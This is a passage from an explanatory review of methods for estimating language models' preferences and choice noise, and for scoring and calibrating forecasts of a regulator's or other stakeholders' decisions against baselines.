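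If the expected utilities are known and differ, choices determine α just as they determine β. Helzner also estimates beliefs and utilities from the same choices, and these are much harder to separate. For example, an option has an expected utility of 0.6 if it offers a 60% chance of the best consequence, worth 1, and otherwise the worst, worth 0. It also has an expected utility of 0.6 if it offers a 20% chance of the best consequence and an 80% chance of a middling one worth 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Choices depend only on the expected utility, so they don't distinguish these two cases. In simulations, Helzner recovered α quite precisely under the study's assumptions about likely parameter values, but the beliefs and utilities remained very uncertain.

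With unlimited data, adding gambles with stated probabilities identifies the utilities, because the analyst doesn't have to infer the model's beliefs about those probabilities. With a realistic number of choices, the range of plausible utilities was less than 1% narrower than with the same number of ordinary choices.

Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sorted insurance claims and chose between bets on urns at different sampling temperatures. Temperature had a detectable effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task, and the results for the other two were inconclusive.

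A high α means that a model's choices fit expected utility for some set of beliefs and utilities, but those utilities may differ from the ones it expressed when asked about outcomes. An analyst also can't compare an α from a questionnaire with one from a task that has different consequences, because utilities of 0 and 1 then stand for different things. To measure a gap between answers and actions with this method, she would have to use the same consequences in the questionnaire and the task.

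### Estimating preferences and errors together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared answers and actions in this way, using outcomes they could describe in the same terms. Their utility function weights a model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and an environmental outcome. They fitted it to 15 sets of questions from economics and psychology, then separately to each of three games. In the games, the model played up to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule it knew in advance. Each round, it chose a number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute to a common fund.

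A model might contribute little because it doesn't care about its partner, but also because it ignores later rounds or repeats its last move out of habit. The choice formula allows for these possibilities:

P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω) P_full(a) + ω P_one(a)] + ε/n.

P_full is the logit probability of action a when the model plans to the end of the game, and P_one is the logit probability when it plans only for the current round. ω is the probability that the model plans only for the current round, ε is the lapse rate, and n is the number of actions. Both P_full and P_one include a bonus or penalty for repeating the previous action, and P_full can discount later rounds.

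Without any instructions about what to value, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B all answered the questions as if a token for the partner were worth about as much as one for themselves. But in every game, they acted as if the partner's tokens were worth almost nothing. They also gave less weight to the environment in the games than in their answers.

The difference can reverse a forecast. In the last round of a game, suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to that player and 0.8 to the partner. The player then loses a net 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the partner gains 0.8. A player that weights both payoffs equally should give all ten tokens, but one that counts only its own payoff should give none.

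Short-sighted planning can't explain the gap in final rounds, because no later rounds remain. Even in those rounds, all three models earned more for themselves in every game than the utilities from the questions predicted.

Utilities fitted to one game were better at predicting choices in another. Abels and colleagues gave each language model 23 personas with specified priorities, fitted the full utility model to one game, and applied it unchanged to the others. The fitted model usually predicted the chosen action at least as often as a benchmark that knew the persona's priorities and assumed nearly perfect play. However, both games' prompts contained the same persona instructions, so part of this success shows only that a language model followed them similarly in each. There were also exceptions, such as the persona that told models to care only about the environment. For that persona, the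 average fitted environmental weight was 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss but 0.42 in one about using up a common resource.

The method identifies the relative weights only if its utility function and its account of planning are right. It fixes the size of the weights so that they aren't confused with precision, and it repeats many scenarios to measure how much the choices vary. But Abels and colleagues don't claim to separate preferences from errors uniquely. Several combinations of selfishness, short planning and discounting may fit the same choices. Each game also had only one wording, and different wording might change the estimates.

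### Three explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is that the question itself produces the elicited utilities. A model may answer a question about sharing money as people do in its training data, then follow different patterns when the prompt describes a game. The results from Abels and colleagues fit this well, since the models divided tokens in both settings and only the situation changed. The medical results also fit, because putting a probability in the prompt changed the costs that the decisions implied. High accuracy on held-out forced choices can't rule this out, because those choices have the same format as the ones used to estimate the utilities.

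The utilities may also be real but not motivate the model to try harder. A model might consistently steer money towards one country when it has to choose, yet write no better when doing so would benefit that country. Slama and colleagues' results on donation advice and task performance look like this. One possible reason is that training gives a model many examples of trying harder when instructed to, and perhaps none of trying harder for a promised reward.

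Alternatively, the writing competition may not have engaged the models' preferences. The models had no evidence that the sponsor existed or that better writing would change who won. They did write worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so they weren't simply ignoring the promises. But training them to avoid helping with harm could produce that effect even if they didn't use utilities. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes separately and didn't test whether writing quality followed a single utility scale from harmful through neutral to good outcomes.

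An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by using the same outcomes in three tasks. The model would first answer forced-choice questions. It would then control a real budget and decide which outcomes to fund. Finally, it would do work where it could see that better results led to larger payments towards a given outcome.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Spending doesn't follow the elicited ranking | The utilities are products of the question |
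| Spending follows the ranking, but the quality of work doesn't, even when the model sees the payments | The utilities are real but don't motivate effort |
| Quality follows the ranking once the payments are visible and clearly depend on it | The writing competition failed to engage the preferences |

The researchers would need to repeat the spending task in several wordings, because a ranking that holds in only one would again depend on how the question was asked. They would also need a comparison condition that asks the model to try harder, to show that its work could have been better.

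Until someone runs such an experiment, an analyst forecasting a model's actions has more reason to trust utilities fitted to similar actions than utilities fitted to questions about outcomes. If she has to rely on questions, she can at least ask them with the same options, information and instructions the model will have when it decides. She can also compare the predictions with a few trial decisions before relying on them.

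## Checking forecasts of human stakeholders

An analyst who uses a language model's estimates of the regulator's utilities has to test the resulting forecasts against what the regulator decides. This requires a way to score probabilities and a baseline to compare the score with.

### Scoring a forecast

The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the option the stakeholder chose:

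log loss = −ln P_chosen.

The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the options:

Brier score = Σ_i (P_i − y_i)²,

where y_i is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. (With two options, some papers report half this sum.) Lower scores are better on both measures.

The forecast of the regulator's decision was 57.4% for approval, 34.8% for conditions and 7.8% for rejection. If she approves, the log loss is −ln 0.574 = 0.555 and the Brier score is 0.426² + 0.348² + 0.078² = 0.309. The table compares this forecast with two simple ones, for two possible outcomes. For the past frequencies, we assume that she approved 50% of earlier applications, attached conditions to 30% and rejected 20%.

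| Forecast | Log loss if she approves | Log loss if she rejects | Brier score if she approves | Brier score if she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, β = 1 | 0.555 | 2.555 | 0.309 | 1.301 |
| Equal probabilities | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Past frequencies | 0.693 | 1.609 | 0.380 | 0.980 |

On average, both scores are lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. Suppose the regulator can only approve or reject, and approves 70% of the time. If the forecast probability of approval is q, the average log loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This reaches its minimum of 0.611 when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), or q = 0.7. A forecast of 90% averages 0.765, worse than the 0.693 from always forecasting 50%. Counting how often the regulator chose the favoured option would not distinguish the 70% forecast from the 90% one, because both favour approval.

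The two scores differ most when something unlikely happens. The logit model gave a chance of about 1 in 5,200 that the regulator would revoke the company's licence. If the regulator did revoke it, the log loss would be 8.6, while the Brier score can never exceed 2. Log loss is therefore the better measure if the analyst cares about rare disasters, though one careless mistake by the regulator can dominate the average. Log loss is infinite when something happens that was forecast to have zero probability.

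### Calibration

Forecasts are calibrated if the options given a 70% chance are chosen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, the analyst groups similar forecasts and compares the average forecast in each group with how often the options in that group were chosen.

Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Suppose the regulator approves 90% of strong applications and 50% of weak ones, and receives equal numbers of each. An analyst who forecasts 70% every time is calibrated overall, with an average Brier score of 0.42. Separate forecasts of 90% and 50% are also calibrated but score better, at 0.34, because they distinguish the two kinds of application. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) credits Murphy with the standard way of splitting a score into calibration and refinement.

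### Held-out choices and baselines

The analyst should score forecasts only on decisions that she did not use to fit the utilities, set β or choose the prompt. If the decisions are dated, she can fit to the earlier ones and test on the later ones. A random split would let her use later decisions to predict earlier ones.

A language model's training data may also include reports of the decision it is forecasting. For a well-known regulator, the safest test uses decisions made after the model's training data end, with web search turned off. Otherwise the model may score well only because it had access to the outcome.

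The score should also be compared with baselines. The easiest to beat assigns equal probability to each of the n options, which gives a log loss of ln n. A forecast based on the stakeholder's past choice frequencies is harder to beat, because a regulator who approves nearly everything is easy to predict without a model of her preferences.

The third baseline is to give the same language model the same information and ask it for each option's probability without using utilities. If these probabilities score as well as the logit forecast, the utilities add nothing for this list of options, though they may still help with a new list. The probabilities will depend on the model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) elicited probabilities over sets of options from nine open-weight models and found that the models disagreed strongly, but there is no human data yet to show which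 was closest.

Small improvements over a baseline take many decisions to detect. Suppose the logit forecast's log loss is on average 0.05 lower than that of a forecast based on past frequencies, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across decisions. The analyst needs about 400 decisions before the average difference equals two standard errors.

### Predicting one person's choice

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra et al., 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with people who faced the same choices. Each choice presented a pair of short life stories about fictional people and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The stories came from 28 templates. The researchers randomly varied each character's income, age at death and year of death, and whether the story mentioned hardship at work or good health. After weighting to resemble the US adult population,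 the online sample contained 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. GPT-5.4 answered as "an adult American", either at once or after reasoning, before the researchers published any human results.

GPT-5.4's choice between two stories predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who saw the same pair chose the same story 61% of the time, while GPT-5.4 matched a person's choice about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first.

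Another person's choice is an easy benchmark to beat, because it reflects different tastes as well as noise. The researchers measured the noise by showing 2,051 people one of their pairs again about four weeks later. These people chose the same story 74% of the time, so their earlier answers predicted their later choices better than GPT-5.4 did.

Abdel Haq and colleagues separated noise from differences in taste by assuming that each person has a fixed preference within a pair but answers at random with probability ν, like the lapse rate described earlier. The correlation between two answers by the same person is then (1 − ν)², because both answers have to follow the preference. The observed correlation was 0.489, so ν is 1 − √0.489, or 30%. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gave 9% without reasoning and 6% with it, so the model's choices were much less noisy than people's.

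With the noise removed, an average of 80% of people preferred the more popular story in a pair. Noise lowers the observed share to 71%. A forecaster who always knew the majority's preference would therefore be right 71% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-5.4. Knowing each person's own preference would raise this to 85%. These estimates assume that people answer at random equally often for close and lopsided pairs, whereas in a logit model people choose against their own preference more often when the pair is close.

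The gap between 71% and 85% comes from differences between people, and giving GPT-5.4 information about them didn't close it. The researchers first gave it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added answers to eight questions about attitudes to risk, money, long life and similar matters. Without reasoning, agreement rose from 66.3% to 66.5% and then to 67.8%. With reasoning, it rose from 67.8% to 68.0%, then fell to 66.6%. The information changed many of the model's choices, but few of the changes matched the person better.

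### Matching average trade-offs

A model can predict individuals poorly and still get a population's average trade-offs right. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated these trade-offs by fitting a regression to the choices and dividing each attribute's coefficient by the coefficient on income. The division cancels out differences in noise.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's values for the 28 story templates were close to people's. The slope between the two sets of values was 1.00, and the human values explained 84% of the variation in the model's. The model's value for a longer life was 44% above the human one, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% below to 91% above. Its value for avoiding hardship at work was 32% below the human one. With reasoning, the two values were 126% and 75% above the human ones. Reasoning made the model slightly better at predicting choices but worse at estimating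 trade-offs. An analyst needs those trade-offs to forecast how a choice changes when an option changes.

Other comparisons have only averages for the human data. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three language models choose between hotel rooms on a user's behalf. They fitted a logit model to each language model's choices in 240 pairs of rooms. Dividing an attribute's coefficient by the absolute value of the price coefficient gives the willingness to pay for that attribute. The table compares some of the results with estimates for people from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues, in Hong Kong dollars per night.

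| Attribute | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 226 | 325 | 304 | 165 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

People valued the view most, but all three language models valued club access more. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures as a reference for interpreting the models' values, not as the right answers. They had no individual people's choices to predict, held out none of the models' choices for testing, and didn't compare choice noise. The fitted logit models explained the language models' choices well, especially Gemini's, but that shows only that Gemini followed a consistent rule.

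The third comparison uses a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between profiles with randomly varied attributes. Jens Hainmueller and Daniel Hopkins asked people to act as American immigration officials and choose between pairs of applicants. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a similar task with 10,000 new random pairs, then fitted a logit model to each set of choices. Here are four of the coefficients.

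| Comparison | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job contract, instead of planning to look for work | 0.61 | 2.37 | 4.39 |
| Doctor instead of janitor | 0.74 | 1.95 | 2.68 |
| Used an interpreter instead of speaking fluent English | −0.84 | −2.01 | −1.96 |
| From Iraq instead of India | −0.63 | −0.09 | 0.36 |

Mao and Zhao conclude that the language models' decisions closely resemble people's. Most of the large effects do have the same direction, but the choice probabilities are far apart. If two applicants differ only in that one has a job contract, that applicant's fitted probability of being chosen is 65% when people choose and 99% when GPT-4 does.

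A difference in noise could explain some of this, but noise alone would make every GPT-4 coefficient the same multiple of the human one, as in Swait and Louviere's test. The multiple is 7.2 for the job contract, 3.6 for the doctor and 2.3 for the interpreter, and the coefficient for Iraq has the opposite sign, so the trade-offs differ too. Mao and Zhao didn't separate the two causes or repeat questions to measure noise. They also didn't test whether the models could predict any individual's choices, and both models are now several generations old.

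### Finding the cause of a bad score

If β is wrong but the utilities are right, the forecasts rank the options correctly but are poorly calibrated. In the life-story data, GPT-5.4 without reasoning would choose its preferred story about 96% of the time if asked repeatedly, under the researchers' noise model, but only about 68% of people would choose that story. Using 96% as the forecast for people gives an average log loss of 1.03, much worse than the 0.69 from forecasting 50%. Multiplying the log-odds by about a quarter lowers the forecast to 68% and the log loss to 0.63, without changing which story is the favourite.

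This correction has worked in other settings. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate online content, found every general-purpose model overconfident. Dividing each model's log-odds by one fitted number, between 2.7 and 9.0, reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But the right number for one kind of question can be wrong for another. In *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a correction fitted to synthetic questions raised the log loss on one public dataset from 0.123 to 0.232. The analyst should therefore fit β to decisions like the ones she wants to forecast, then check it on others.

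Forecasts that don't capture differences between people can be calibrated for the group but wrong for everyone in it. Suppose one regulator approves 95% of applications and another approves 45%. A forecast of 70% for both is right on average, but it is consistently too low for the first regulator and too high for the second. The analyst has to check calibration separately for each person to detect this error. A mixed logit model, updated with each regulator's own decisions, can then estimate the difference.

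Language models seem prone to this error because their answers vary less than people's. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model rating people's abilities gave the maximum score every time a description used the word "only" in a certain way, even at a sampling temperature of 1. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that Llama 70B's decisions in operations-management experiments clustered around a few values, while people's were spread out. Raising the temperature can spread the answers, but it doesn't show which person would give which answer.

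Stereotyped role-play, by contrast, makes people look more different than they are. GPT-4o's willingness to pay for club access was HK$160 when Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student on a tight budget, and HK$12,730 when they described a business traveller whose company was paying. The human estimates were HK$411 for leisure travellers and HK$513 for business travellers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the prompts asked for a stay as "budget-friendly" or as "comfortable" as possible. Still, Gemini followed the student's instructions so literally that it chose the cheaper room every time, while a real student might pay a little more for a refundable booking. The simulated politicians described earlier may have the same problem. An analyst can detect it by scoring forecasts with and without the personal description.

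When a list contains duplicate options, their combined forecast probability rises with the number of versions listed, while the real frequency stays the same. If the regulator attaches conditions about as often when the list contains two versions of that choice as when it contains five, the analyst should merge the versions into one option.

The last common failure is that the utilities shift with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. Llama's willingness to pay for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864 when the prompt no longer mentioned the breakfast and evening cocktails. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value of the harbour view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. In the life-story experiment, when GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, its position bias was five times as strong as people's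 and in the opposite direction.

People also respond to wording, so sensitivity to it isn't always an error. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that cues about pleasure made the average language model more than twice as likely to choose a premium product as cues about usefulness did, and such cues also influence people. The analyst therefore needs to know what the stakeholder will read. If the company's application praises its safety plan at length, the prompt should probably include that text. Any effect of praise that appears only in the analyst's summary is an error in the estimated utilities.

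### Tests on named stakeholders

No published study appears to have elicited a named person's utilities from a language model, converted them to choice probabilities and scored these against the person's later decisions. The life-story researchers say they cannot establish that they have revealed the preferences of specific individuals.

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, came close in one respect, because they used real individuals and their later choices. They asked 781 online workers to describe the tasks they liked, and a language model turned each description into utilities for 50 tasks. Two days later, 704 of the workers chose among up to three tasks, each assigned by a different method. One method used the model's utilities, and another, random serial dictatorship, let workers pick in random order according to their own rankings.

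Rusak and colleagues write in their abstract that when many people wanted the same tasks, participants preferred the matches based on the model's utilities to simpler alternatives. In their results, the utility-based tasks became more popular under those conditions, but participants chose the tasks from random serial dictatorship most often. The experiment compared methods of assigning tasks, and the paper doesn't report how often people picked the option with the highest utility, which is what an analyst would want to know.

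Their study also gives a reason to test forecasts on choices from short lists. The workers ranked all 50 tasks, starting from a random order. Fully sorting such a list takes about 39 moves, but the average final ranking was only 19 moves from where it started. Many people arranged their favourites and left the rest in place, so much of their rankings was random.

Judges are the most promising named stakeholders for a test, because they make many recorded decisions. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) has language models predict a US Supreme Court justice's yes-or-no answer to a legal question. The prompt includes a profile of 14 tendencies drawn from opinions the justice wrote before the case, and the same prompt without the profile is the baseline. But the profile isn't a set of utilities, and the prompt asks for one answer instead of a probability, so the answers can't be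 checked for calibration. The prompt also tells the model not to use information from the actual outcome, but the model may still use it if the case was in its training data.

Simple methods can be hard to beat. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an earlier method by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo that predicted 83% of individual justices' votes using the justices' past votes and the other eight justices' votes in the same case, but no information about the case's content. Someone forecasting before the decision wouldn't have those eight votes, but past votes alone would be a sensible baseline.

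The analyst can write down the probabilities before each of her own regulator's decisions, along with the list of options, the prompt and the model version. Even a short record can expose a large error. If five of 20 forecasts made at 95% fail, the forecasts are almost certainly overconfident, because calibrated, independent forecasts would produce five or more failures less than 0.3% of the time.
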